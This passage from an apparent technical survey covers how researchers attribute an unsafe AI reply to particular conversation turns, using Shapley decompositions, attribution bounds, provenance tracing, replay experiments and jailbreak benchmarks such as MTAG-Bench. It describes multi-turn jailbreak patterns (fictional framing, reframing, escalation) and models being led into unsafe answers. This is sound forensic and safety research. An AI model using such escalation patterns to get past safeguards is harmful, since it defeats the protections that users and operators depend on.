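He proves that a decomposition has all four properties if and only if it fits the formula above. If the earlier cause never prevents the later one, the first three properties are enough.

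The proof divides the message's separate effect, the reply's separate effect and their interaction one at a time, which linearity allows just as additivity did for the Shapley value. If only the message has an effect, the reply must get no credit, so the message gets all of its direct effect because the credits have to add up. If only the reply has an effect, the message can get a share, λ₁, only to the extent that it changed whether the reply occurred. Dividing the interaction in a similar way gives λ₂ and λ₃, and the third property keeps all the shares between 0 and 1.

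The list omits Shapley's symmetry axiom, which would force an even split, so it doesn't determine the shares any further. An analyst who wants a single answer has to add an argument, for example that a model is responsible for what it agrees to, however it came to be asked. The formula shows which λ the argument concerns.

### Why the last cause shouldn't get everything by default

Advertisers often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, which is called last-touch attribution. The equivalent for a conversation would be to put all the blame on the turn just before the failure. In the example, the message would get 0 and the reply 0.80.

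No choice of shares gives this result. The message has a direct effect of 0.10 that doesn't involve the reply, so the message must get at least 0.10 and the reply can get at most 0.70. The rule fails the second property. Suppose the final reply was unsafe 80% of the time when the user had sent the message, whether or not the model had agreed. Last-touch attribution would still give the agreement all the credit, because it assigns credit only by the order of the causes.

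Chronological accounting with subset scores can also give the final turn more credit, but for a better reason. The score rises by 0.70 when the model agrees, so the reply gets 0.70 and the message keeps its 0.10.

Giving all the credit to the first cause is no safer as a general rule. It is acceptable in the example because the model would never have agreed without the message. If the model would have agreed with or without the message, the reply has a direct effect of 0.30, and credit for the message can be no more than 0.50.

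### Attribution bounds

Since many decompositions are acceptable, Weitze proposes reporting attribution bounds, the smallest and largest credit each cause gets under any of them. In the example, the bounds are 0.10 to 0.80 for the message and 0 to 0.70 for the reply. If the model agrees either way, they narrow to 0.10 to 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.70. The remaining width of 0.40 comes entirely from the interaction, which is the same order dependence as in earlier sections. In the original example, the indirect effect adds another 0.30 to the width.

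The credits must add up to 0.80, so the ranges are not independent. If the message gets 0.80, the reply gets 0.

Weitze calculates the bounds for two published experiments. In one, 265 people read a news story about immigration that focused on either Latino or European immigrants. The researchers then measured the readers' anxiety and their attitudes toward immigrants. The story is the earlier cause and anxiety the later one, and together they raised negative sentiment by 0.451 standard deviations:

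| | Lowest credit | Highest credit |
|---|---|---|
| Story's focus | 0.037 | 0.156 |
| Anxiety | 0.295 | 0.413 |

The story's credit at the lower bound is not statistically distinguishable from zero, whereas at the upper bound it is clearly positive. A researcher who wanted to play down or emphasize the effect of the news could therefore find an acceptable decomposition to suit. But anxiety gets more credit than the story in every case, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice. (The calculation assumes that, among people with similar backgrounds who read the same story, anxiety was as good as random.)

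Of the estimated joint parts, the indirect effect is positive (0.068) and the interactions are negative (−0.025 and −0.024), so running a few orders can miss part of the range. The sequential decompositions attribute about 0.04, 0.09 or 0.11 to the story, depending on the order and the treatment of anxiety. None reaches 0.156, which requires attributing all of the indirect effect and none of the interactions to the story.

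The other experiment gave growth-stunted toddlers in Jamaica psychosocial stimulation, a nutritional supplement, both, or neither, and researchers measured their earnings decades later. Chance decided who got each treatment, so neither could cause the other. The interaction was also close to zero. The bounds for stimulation's effect on log earnings are 0.172 to 0.178. The acceptable attribution methods therefore give nearly the same answer, but the estimates themselves are still uncertain because the follow-up included only 105 people and the combined effect of 0.119 is not statistically significant.

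Weitze proves that no experiment of the usual kind can measure the bounds for human subjects without further assumptions. Some of the necessary quantities combine two incompatible situations, such as what people would have bought if they had missed the first advertisement but had still seen the second whenever they would have seen it after the first. With a language model, an investigator can create this combination by letting the model reply to the message, blanking the message but keeping the reply, and requesting the final reply again. The score of 0.30 in the example comes from such a conversation. The problem remains when the later turn comes from a human user, who can't go back and respond as if the earlier turn had never happened.

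The bounds are harder to interpret when an earlier turn prevents a later one. Suppose the user's message makes the model suspicious, so it declines, although it would have agreed if the message had been blank. The real conversation scores 0.10. If the analyst removes the message first and lets the reply change in response, the score rises to 0.30. The message gets −0.20, and the compliant reply, which never occurred, gets 0.30. Across all acceptable decompositions, this absent reply can get anything from −0.40 to 0.70. Weitze's second property allows this because it rules out credit only for a later cause that couldn't have occurred in either situation. Crediting a reply that never occurred is a strange way to assign blame for a transcript, though it may make sense for measuring the average effect of a policy.

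### Making decisions when the bounds are wide

As Weitze points out, a single decision can be best even when the bounds are wide, because a decision depends on what each available action would achieve. It doesn't require dividing the past effect among its causes.

Suppose an unsafe reply causes a loss of 100 units for the company operating the model, so the conversation in the example has an expected loss of 80. The company could block messages like the user's, which would reduce the risk to 0 but cause a loss of 15 by obstructing legitimate role-play. Or it could train the model to decline such requests, which would leave a risk of 0.10 and cause a loss of 2 by making the model less useful. Training is better because its total expected loss is 10 + 2 = 12, compared with 15 for blocking. If blocking caused a loss of only 5, it would be the better choice, even though the attribution bounds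 would be the same.

Weitze therefore recommends working out the best decision directly where possible and using attribution bounds mainly to communicate. Bounds help when nobody yet knows what decision will follow, or when a report's readers have different purposes. Engineers, regulators and the public may all read an incident report, for example. For them, "between 0.10 and 0.80" is less satisfying than a single figure, but it shows how much that figure would have depended on the analyst's choice of method.

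### Tracing where information came from

An investigator reading a long transcript first needs to know which earlier turns led to which later ones. This is difficult with software agents because they look things up, summarize the results and act on their own summaries. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Standard tools, which score every earlier turn in a single pass, point to the turn just before that statement. That turn confirms a cancellation but doesn't mention insurance.

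The actual source is further back. The agent had earlier decided that the customer was eligible, based on a health reason the customer had given and an insurance record. It had found that record through a series of lookups that began with a user ID from the start of the conversation. A single pass misses the customer's two messages because the agent had included their content in its own intermediate turns. Tang and colleagues call this provenance collapse. As in last-touch attribution, the nearest turn gets credit for information it only passed on or, in this case, never contained.

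Their method, Tokengeist, works backward one step at a time:

1. It starts with a passage in one of the model's replies and scores every earlier sentence for its connection to that passage. One way to do this is to average the attention that the model pays to each sentence while producing the passage.
2. It gives each earlier turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence and keeps the top three turns.
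3. If a selected turn comes from the user or the system prompt, the trace stops there. If it is the result of a tool, the trace moves to the model's turn that called the tool.
4. If it is one of the model's own turns, the method treats that turn as the new passage to explain and repeats the process, up to eight steps back.
5. Finally, it discards any link that scores less than 85% as high as the strongest link from the same turn.

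The result is a map of links from the passage back to its original sources. To test such maps, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a benchmark of 3,970 passages from 685 conversations in which agents use tools. The longest chain from a passage to its source has 17 links. Language models generated candidate reference maps, and the researchers selected among them mostly by majority vote. In an early check of 100 maps, three of the researchers accepted 95 as correct or nearly so.

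With averaged attention, a single pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and the set of conversations. Tokengeist found 82% to 94%. It was less successful at reconstructing the exact links. On a measure that combines missed and mistaken links, its average score rose from 38 to 70 in the set with shorter chains and from 19 to 53 in the set with longer chains.

The number of links between a source and the passage seems to matter more than how many turns back the source is. In the set with shorter chains, we can compare sources no more than four turns back. A single pass found 65% of those linked directly to the passage, but only 30% of those two or three links away. Tokengeist found about 90% of both. In the longer chains, automatically following tool calls back without tracing the model's own turns barely helped to find sources.

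These results show where information came from, not a turn's causal share of an outcome. Tang and colleagues state that their measures show agreement with an annotation standard, "not with the model's internal causal graph". The annotators were asked whether a turn was causally necessary, but they judged this by reading transcripts, without removing any turns to see what changed.

In the larger set of conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns, but Tokengeist traced them using the attention of much smaller open-weight models. Those models' attention can indicate where information appears in a transcript, but it doesn't measure what influenced GPT-4.1. In another test, Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a comparison of how similar two passages are in meaning. Step-by-step tracing still raised the share of sources found from 40% to 77% in the longer conversations. Similarity of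 meaning is often enough to follow a fact through a transcript, whether or not the model relied on that fact.

Tracing where the information in a reply came from does not always identify the turns that influenced it. A user might mention a fact that the model would have stated anyway, in which case the trace leads to the user's message but removing the message changes nothing. A message can also change a model's behavior without supplying any information in the final reply. Flattery, pressure and role-play may all work this way, and they are what someone investigating a jailbreak is looking for. The benchmark's annotators were instructed to leave out turns that only state a general goal, so a method could miss such turns and still get a perfect score.

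Even a correct map wouldn't determine each cause's share. In the two-cause example, it would show a link from the unsafe reply to the model's agreement and another from the agreement to the user's message. Multiplying the strengths of these links doesn't give a single value for the indirect effect. The link between the message and the agreement has a strength of 1, because the message fully determines whether the model agrees. But the agreement raises the risk by 0.30 if the message is blank and by 0.70 if it is intact, so the product could be either figure.

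## What it means to remove a turn and run the conversation again

An investigator who removes a turn must decide whether to leave a gap or put something in its place, and what to do with the text that came after it. Two analysts can apply the same attribution rule to the same transcript and still disagree because one deleted a message and the other rewrote it. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 methods into one framework and defines each by three choices, one of which is how the method removes information.

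### Deletion, placeholders and rewrites

Deleting a message is the simplest edit, but it can leave two messages from the same speaker side by side, and a later message may refer to something that is no longer there. Replacing the message with a placeholder keeps the structure intact. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* replaced the model's earlier replies with the words "Response provided" so that user and model still took turns.

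A placeholder has an effect of its own, though, because it can show the model that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested how well models identify text left out of a document. Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised scores by 41.9% on average. Chat models aren't normally asked to find gaps, but a marked gap is still clearly a different input from an unmarked one. A placeholder that reads "message removed" might make a model more suspicious and lower the risk of an unsafe reply, whatever the original message contained.

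*ICE* (2026) shows how much the choice between deleting words and replacing them can matter when researchers test attributions to individual words. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a Llama 3.2 model's attention-based attributions scored 86.4% when the researchers deleted words and 42.6% when they filled the gaps with retrieved text. On long film reviews, the same model's attributions scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with filled gaps, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text. So an analyst can't correct for deletion by assuming that it always biases results in the same direction.

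Whether earlier turns seem to help or hurt can depend on what replaces them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often improved its next answer, while replacing them with the placeholder made answers modestly worse.

In one test, the length of earlier replies seemed to matter less than their content. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced each earlier reply in 264 conversations with the word "Acknowledged", and then with that word repeated to match the reply's original length. The average score rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 with the repeated word.

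A matched rewrite changes only the feature suspected of causing the behavior, such as a role-play framing, and keeps the rest of the message as similar as possible. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) did this with messages that people had sent to an AI coach. The researchers rewrote one message, kept the conversation history fixed, and compared whether the coach's next turn contained a particular kind of response before and after the rewrite. They used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs in which nothing changed and checks whether the rest changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. The effects appeared with four models from three providers.

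Any rewrite also changes the wording, so it needs a control. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), which edits messages in online discussions to see how a simulated participant's opinion shifts, includes a paraphrase that keeps the relevant content. Suppose a conversation has an outcome score of 0.80. The score falls to 0.72 when the role-play message is paraphrased and to 0.35 when it is rewritten without the role-play. Rewording accounts for 0.08 of the fall to 0.35, and removing the role-play accounts for about 0.37.

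Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing any single replacement. To score one token in a prompt, they calculate

log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ].

The denominator averages over every possible token at that position, weighted by its probability there. An investigator can't list every possible message, but could sample messages that other users sent at a similar point. The credit would then measure the effect of the real message relative to a typical one, so it would change if typical users changed.

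Replacing turns with a placeholder suits a first pass over a long transcript because it takes little work and treats every turn alike. A matched rewrite with a paraphrase control is much better evidence for a claim about why a particular message mattered.

### What happens to the text that came later

The investigator always requests the final reply again. Between the edited turn and that reply, she has three main options:

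| Later model replies | Later user messages | Effects of the edited turn that the score includes |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | Its direct effect on the final reply |
| Generated again | As recorded | Also its effects through the model's later replies |
| Generated again | Written again | Also its effects through the user's later messages |

Keeping all later text unchanged can leave the deleted information in the conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions living in Paris and then wants the model to forget it. Deleting that statement and the model's acknowledgment isn't enough, because two later replies still reveal the location. Limiting the model to the last five messages doesn't help either, because the location reaches the eighth message through the fourth, even though the original statement is no longer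 in view.

Ohrimenko therefore argues that an investigator who deletes a message should also delete every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply it wrote with those replies in its context, and so on. In an ordinary chat, where the model receives the whole history each time, this means every later reply. An investigator may still want to keep those replies unchanged to isolate the message's direct effect. But if she does so without thinking about it, she will credit later replies with information they only repeated, much as happened with the single-pass traces in the tests by Tang and colleagues.

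Generating the replies again solves this problem only for the model's messages. The user's recorded messages may still repeat the deleted information, and they may no longer fit the new replies. For example, "Yes, use the second version" makes no sense if the new reply doesn't offer two versions.

The remaining option is to let the user write a new response, and the results then depend heavily on how the user behaves. In the earlier role-play example, replacing the model's agreement with a refusal while keeping the harmful request cut the risk from 0.80 to 0.10, so the agreement's attribution was 0.70. If half of users gave up after a refusal, the risk would fall to 0.05 and the attribution would be 0.75. If users instead rephrased the request until the risk climbed back to 0.40, the attribution would be only 0.40.

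The original user is rarely available, so investigators use another language model to play the user. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared such simulations with real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. When real users continued the conversation, they pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the user from the same point, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request, compared with 5.7% of real users' messages.

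Two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, came close to the real difference between challenges and endorsements, but they pushed back much more often overall. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that more capable models were not necessarily more faithful users. A refusal is similar to a challenge, so a jailbreak investigation that relies on one simulated user could partly be measuring that simulator's habits. Running two or three different simulators would show how much those habits affect the results.

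### Edits also change the presentation order

Deleting a turn keeps the remaining messages in order but shifts their positions and gives some of them new neighbors. Moving a turn changes what the model has read before each message. Recent experiments suggest that neither change is safe to ignore.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. They attribute the gap to the way these models process each token using only the tokens before it. If the options come first, the model processes them without the passage and can't revise the result later.

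Several tests support this. When the passage came last, accuracy was almost the same as with no passage, and repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points. When the passage came first, blocking the options from drawing on it cut accuracy to 42.5%. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and letting them reason before answering halved the gap, so the effect may be smaller in the best current models. Still, the same mechanism applies to a harmful request that comes before the story meant to justify it.

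Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, asked fifteen models which of two labels was more common among 2,000 short items. The order of the items doesn't change the right answer, but every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst orders. For some models the difference was about 90 points. Models generally did best when items with the majority label came first. These figures don't apply directly to conversations, because most conversations are far shorter and their messages aren't independent, but the effect was still visible with 100 items.

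*MaxShapley* (2025), a method for dividing credit among the sources of an AI-generated search answer, handles order dependence by shuffling the sources before each call to the model. This works for search results because their order is arbitrary, but shuffling conversation turns would mostly produce conversations that nobody could have had. It is better to replace the removed turn with a placeholder of similar length, which disturbs the rest of the layout as little as possible.

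### Editing one reply at a time

The most detailed test of single-turn edits in ordinary conversations is Turn Surgery, the experiment in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* that replaced one model reply at a time and regenerated the later ones. The conversations came from a benchmark that reveals a task to the model piece by piece over several messages. The researchers chose 237 of the 977 eligible conversations before seeing any results. The sample covered five models and six kinds of task, including math and coding, and yielded 1,440 usable edits, about six per conversation.

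At least one edit improved the final result in 151 conversations (63.7%), and two thirds of those had more than one helpful edit. On average, 31.5% of the edits in a conversation helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse.

On pass/fail tasks, at least one edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations. When edits to two different replies each do this, both replies were decisive, meaning that the model would have succeeded if either one had been absent. Each reply has a leave-one-out effect of 1, although there was only one failure to explain. The failure depended on both replies together, so it can't be attributed to just one of them. An investigator who stops at the first decisive turn could easily miss the others.

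The distance between an edited reply and the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with the size of its effect (−0.005). *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), by contrast, finds that a model's behavior in the immediately preceding turn has the strongest influence on whether the behavior continues, with a sharp drop for turns further back. Much of this disagreement may be due to method, though the two studies also measured different behaviors. *Old Habits Die Hard* changes a distant turn while keeping the nearer turns the same, which leaves out any influence that travels through them, whereas Turn Surgery includes the influence that travels through the model's own replies.

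Luck may account for part of the 63.7% figure, because each of the six edits gives the model a new attempt. If each new attempt had a 15% chance of doing better by luck alone, and the attempts were independent, 62% of conversations would show at least one improvement.

A control experiment used 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. For each of 219 edits, the later replies were also regenerated without the edit. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average than these unedited reruns, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.154. Of the edits, 57 did better than the unedited rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. So editing does improve scores on average, but a single improved rerun is weak evidence that a particular reply was at fault.

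Another reason for caution is that the same edit can have a different effect when it is run again. The researchers took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 cases (71.7%), all three runs agreed on whether the edit helped, hurt or did nothing. The model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was zero throughout. Shah explains that commercial services can still vary their answers at this setting because tiny rounding differences depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time.

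Turn Surgery also holds the user's messages fixed. In this benchmark, those messages mainly supply pieces of a task, so a different reply might not have changed them much. A person attempting a jailbreak adapts to each reply, so keeping their messages fixed would miss more of the effect of removing a turn. The experiment also measures how well models complete tasks, which may depend on earlier replies differently than the safety of their answers does.

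### When an irrelevant step appears to matter

The basic edit in Shah's Causal Agent Replay is to have the same AI agent decide one step again from the same starting point. No placeholder is needed because the agent provides the new decision. The agent then continues to the end, and repeating this many times shows how often the bad outcome occurs.

The difficulty is that deciding one step again means deciding every later step again too. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to give a refund that it shouldn't, and then issues it. Suppose also that it makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, whatever happened in the lookup. These are the results of starting again at each step:

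| Step decided again | Chance of a wrong refund | Fall from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Deciding on the refund | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Issuing the refund | 1.00 | 0 |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, even though it has no influence. It gets the 0.70 only because restarting from the lookup gives the agent another chance to make the right decision.

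Shah chooses the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In this example, it is the decision. After that step, trying again no longer rescues the run. The step chosen can depend on the number of runs, since a small sample can miss a late effect or suggest one that isn't real. The rule also locates the last chance to avoid the outcome, which may come well after the original mistake.

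The rule can't divide responsibility between two faults that are both necessary. In that case, testing one fault at a time gives effects that sum to about 2 or about 0. Shah tested a Shapley calculation on an artificial three-step case of this kind, in which two steps had to go wrong for the failure to occur. The calculation assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and about 0 to the irrelevant one.

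We can check these figures by hand. Shah gives the total to explain as 1 − q² = 0.91, which means that each fault has a probability q of 0.30 when the agent decides that step again. The bad outcome has a probability of 1 with both faults held in place, 0.30 with one held, and 0.09 with neither. Each fault's Shapley value is therefore

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455.

The estimates are very close to this. With these probabilities, the two one-at-a-time tests give sums of 1.40 and 0.42. The sums approach 2 and 0 only as the faults become rare. The point-of-commitment rule would select the later of the two steps and give no information about the earlier one.

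These checks are useful for testing that the software does what it should, but Shah's validation uses only synthetic cases, where he built in the right answer. A real agent's steps may interact in many more ways, and an investigator can't look up the true shares.

### Comparing a repair with a placebo

When researchers rerun a failed agent, the second attempt may differ from the first by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems. Running the whole task again reproduced the recorded failure 68.0% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point and continuing from there reproduced it 80.8% of the time. Most reruns that didn't reproduce the original failure must have failed in some other way, because the best method that restarted the whole task succeeded in at most 6.9% of cases, even with three attempts.

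In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) show a model the complete record of an agent's failed run in a simulated online shop, and the model chooses one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, it then does the same with the agent's original action. They credit the model's diagnosis only with the difference between the two success rates.

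In the placebo condition, the researchers picked a step at random and changed nothing, and the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, someone could have credited that success to a diagnosis that didn't exist. Once the placebo rate was subtracted, the random choice scored −0.6 points. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, although none of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

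The placebo has to start at the same step as the repair, because the chance of recovery depends on where the agent restarts. In one failed run of 44 steps, repeating the original action led to success in none of five attempts from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. The same run had more than one possible repair. Sending a better email at step 43 led to success in all five attempts for most of the models that suggested it, while looking up a particular order at step 34 led to success in three of five.

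Canale and Soulis emphasize that an effective repair isn't necessarily the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can work. Benchmarks that compare a diagnosis with a human or model label usually accept only one answer, and the position of that answer can be predictable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on one group of tests. In ReplayRCA, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1. That result comes from 62 failures in one simulated environment, 41 of them from the same agent. Every model failed on five of the 62, perhaps because those needed more than one correction.

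### Noise that looks like order dependence

Random variation between runs can also make credits appear to depend on the accounting order. If the true probability of an unsafe reply is near 0.50, an estimate from 50 runs has a standard error of √(0.25/50), or about 0.07. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.10. An estimated credit of 0.15 is then compatible with no effect.

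Comparing two orders is noisier. Suppose turns X and Y don't interact, and the true scores are 0.40 with both blank, 0.50 with only one intact, and 0.60 with both intact. The true credit for X is 0.10 in either order. The difference between the two estimated credits depends on all four scores, so its standard error is about 0.14. An analyst could plausibly find a credit of 0 in one order and 0.20 in the other, and conclude that the turns interact. Reducing that standard error to 0.05 would take 400 runs for each version.

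In the original three-turn conversation, the context, A, gets a credit of 0.20 when it comes between the request and the reframing, and 0.50 when it comes last. With 50 runs per version, the difference of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.12, so the analyst would probably detect it. With 10 runs, the standard error would be 0.26 and she probably wouldn't. Trying more orders and reporting the range makes false alarms more likely, because the range extends from the most underestimated credit to the most overestimated one.

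A simple check is to calculate the attributions twice with the same accounting order, generating new replies each time. Any difference between the two results is noise, so differences between orders mean little unless they are clearly larger.

Generating fresh replies, however, can keep the credits from adding up exactly to the total. The credits in a sequential decomposition add up only because the intermediate scores cancel, and two separate estimates of the same score won't cancel exactly. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that random sampling can break some of the Shapley axioms in this way. Storing one estimate of each score and reusing it restores the exact total, but any error in that estimate then affects every order that uses it. Shah avoids reusing scores because the credits would then look more certain than they are. An analyst who wants the credits to add up can store the scores, as long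 as she calculates the error bars by resampling the underlying runs.

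## Tracing a jailbreak to particular turns

Researchers who study jailbreaks define the turn responsible for an unsafe reply in at least four ways. These definitions sound similar, but each can point to a different turn in the same conversation.

### Four definitions of the responsible turn

One way to define the turn where a jailbreak happened is as the turn with the first unsafe reply. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this the compliance point and define it as the first turn at which at least two of three safety classifiers flag the model's reply as harmful. The failure becomes visible at this turn, which may be well before the end of the conversation. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) reports that a model can settle into an unsafe stance early in a long conversation, yet refuse about as often on the final turn as a well-aligned model.

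A jailbreak can also be traced to the point at which the conversation first becomes sufficient for harm. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the first turn at which the model's reply, combined with everything before it, would give a capable person enough information to carry out a harmful objective, even if no single reply looks harmful.

An investigator could instead look for a turn whose removal or correction prevents the outcome. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which concerns failures of AI agents, defines the set of steps that would each turn failure into success if corrected alone, then selects the earliest. *ReCast* (2026) also treats the earliest such step as the unique root cause. But choosing the earliest is only a convention when the set contains several steps. The set can also be empty, if no single correction is enough.

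The last option is to give each turn a share of the total, for example by estimating Shapley values, as Shah does for agent failures. An investigator who needs to name one turn can then choose the one with the largest share.

Imagine a conversation with five exchanges:

| Exchange | User's message | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up a fictional context | Goes along with it |
| 2 | Asks a general question | Gives ordinary background |
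| 3 | Reframes the topic and asks for more detail | Supplies the last piece of information needed, in neutral language |
| 4 | Asks for something more dramatic | Writes a passage that sounds threatening but contains nothing useful |
| 5 | Makes the harmful request openly | Gives an unsafe answer |

Suppose messages 1, 3 and 5 affect the final reply exactly as A, B and C did in the three-turn example, and messages 2 and 4 don't affect it. The final reply is then unsafe 80% of the time, and the four definitions give these answers:

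| Definition | Responsible turn |
|---|---|
| First unsafe reply | Reply 4, the first that classifiers flag |
| Earliest point sufficient for harm | Reply 3 |
| Earliest turn whose removal lowers the score by at least 0.40 | Message 1, with a fall of 0.50 |
| Largest share of the total | Message 5, with a Shapley value of 0.40 |

All of these answers are valid. Someone testing a content filter would look at reply 4, and someone deciding when a monitor should have stepped in would look at reply 3. But removing exchange 4 would not have made the final reply any safer, so "the turn where it went wrong" can have no effect on how the conversation ends.

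### How MTAG-Bench tests user messages

Subramanian and colleagues built MTAG-Bench, the largest set of removal experiments on jailbreaks. Its main part has 1,217 unsafe conversations and as many harmless ones, averaging 17.6 turns. No real users took part. In 516 of the unsafe conversations, a language model wrote each user message in response to the previous reply. In the other 701, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models wrote all the user messages in advance. The target models were Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, both modest by current standards.

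For each unsafe conversation, the researchers find the first clearly unsafe reply and choose up to four user messages, some near that reply and some earlier. They replace one whole message, or one of up to six passages, and rerun the conversation. The user's other messages stay as recorded, and the model writes new replies. They count a fall of at least 0.40 in the unsafe score as strong evidence and a fall of between 0.25 and 0.40 as weak evidence. If the score changes by less than 0.15, they can use the text as an example of text that doesn't matter.

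They also discard any test in which rerunning the unedited conversation doesn't reproduce the recorded one exactly. This removes most of the random variation that complicates other replay experiments, but leaves fewer tests.

The replacement messages can themselves affect the score. In the conversations with prewritten messages, a replaced message becomes one of four requests to summarize the discussion so far. If earlier replies contain harmful material, a faithful summary could repeat it, which would keep the score high even if the original message mattered. A summary request could also interrupt an escalation that a blank message would not have interrupted, making the original message look more important than it was.

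Only user messages can receive credit in this design. In the earlier role-play example, replacing the user's message would also remove the model's agreement, so the message would get the full 0.80, its upper attribution bound, and the agreement would get nothing. Subramanian and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to find evidence in what the user wrote. They acknowledge that it leaves out failures that earlier replies, retrieved documents or tool results contributed to. *ReCast* instead considers only the model's actions. A finding that "the user's third message was responsible" may therefore reflect which turns the researchers allowed themselves to edit.

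### Why 579 conversations have no supported passage

Interchangeable passages are one possible reason why 579 of the unsafe conversations had no passage that met even the weaker threshold. The published figures allow a partial test of that explanation.

At least 186 of the 579 conversations contain a whole message that mattered, even though no tested passage did. The researchers sorted conversations by their passage results but tested whole messages separately. Replacing a whole message lowered the score enough to count in 824 unsafe conversations, but only 638 have a supported passage. A message could matter without any tested passage mattering if it made the same point twice, if the important passage was not among the six tested, or if the effect was spread thinly over the whole message.

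That leaves at most 393 conversations with no supported text of either kind. Wrong labels probably explain many of them. Two people independently read the 182 unsafe conversations in the held-out part of the data, including 86 without a supported passage, and judged whether each was at least partially unsafe:

| Held-out conversations without a supported passage | Both said unsafe | One said unsafe | Neither said unsafe | Total |
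|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some whole message supported | 12 | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| No message supported | 24 | 8 | 33 | 65 |
| All | 36 | 10 | 40 | 86 |

In 33 of the 65 conversations without any supported text, neither reader found anything unsafe, so there was probably no failure to explain. In another 24, both readers confirmed a failure, but testing one piece at a time found nothing to explain it.

Interchangeable messages therefore can't explain most of the 579. They could still matter, because those 24 are a fifth of the 117 held-out conversations that both readers considered unsafe. If the held-out data are typical, the full set has about 150 such cases.

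Even these have other possible explanations. The average conversation has almost nine user messages, and the researchers tested at most four, so they may have missed the important one. The effect may also have been gradual. If eight messages each raise the score by 0.10, together they account for 0.80, but none reaches the 0.25 threshold.

Failed replays are a third possibility, though it is hard to estimate how many tests were discarded. In a separate experiment, the researchers regenerated the model's replies in the 182 held-out conversations without editing the user's messages. One judge model found the final reply unsafe in 99 of them and another in only 51. These counts may fall short of 182 partly because they cover only the final reply, and the reply that originally made a conversation unsafe may have come earlier.

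Replacing several messages at once would separate some of these explanations. Replacing two interchangeable messages together would remove the whole 0.80, whereas replacing two of eight messages that each add 0.10 would remove only 0.20. Testing all 16 combinations of four messages in the 24 confirmed conversations would take just 384 replays. This seems worth doing because *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* shows in controlled experiments that one-at-a-time methods fail when a prompt contains redundant material.

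### Deleting the text that MTAG-Probe highlights

Replaying a conversation for every message is slow, so Subramanian and colleagues used their results to train MTAG-Probe, a model that reads each conversation only once. It estimates whether the conversation is unsafe and scores each user message and word as evidence.

To test the scores, the researchers deleted the 15% of user words that the probe scored highest and had the original model write new replies from the first edited message onward. They counted only conversations whose final reply was still unsafe when they regenerated it without the deletions. One judge had helped to label the dataset, while the other, Gemma 4 31B, had played no part in building it. The table gives the share of unsafe final replies that became safe:

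| Deleted words | Original judge (99 conversations) | Gemma 4 (51 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring words | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Same number of words at random | 49.5% | 43.1% |
| Dangerous-sounding words | 33.5% | 39.9% |

Random deletion made nearly half of the replies safe, compared with 84.3% for the probe's deletions. Random deletion may work because losing 15% of a user's words can garble a request, and because a new attempt can turn out differently by chance. The probe's choice of words accounts for the difference of 35 to 41 percentage points, which is a large effect. On a stricter test that considered all the later replies, the probe's deletions succeeded in 55.8% of eligible conversations according to the original judge and 70.4% according to Gemma 4.

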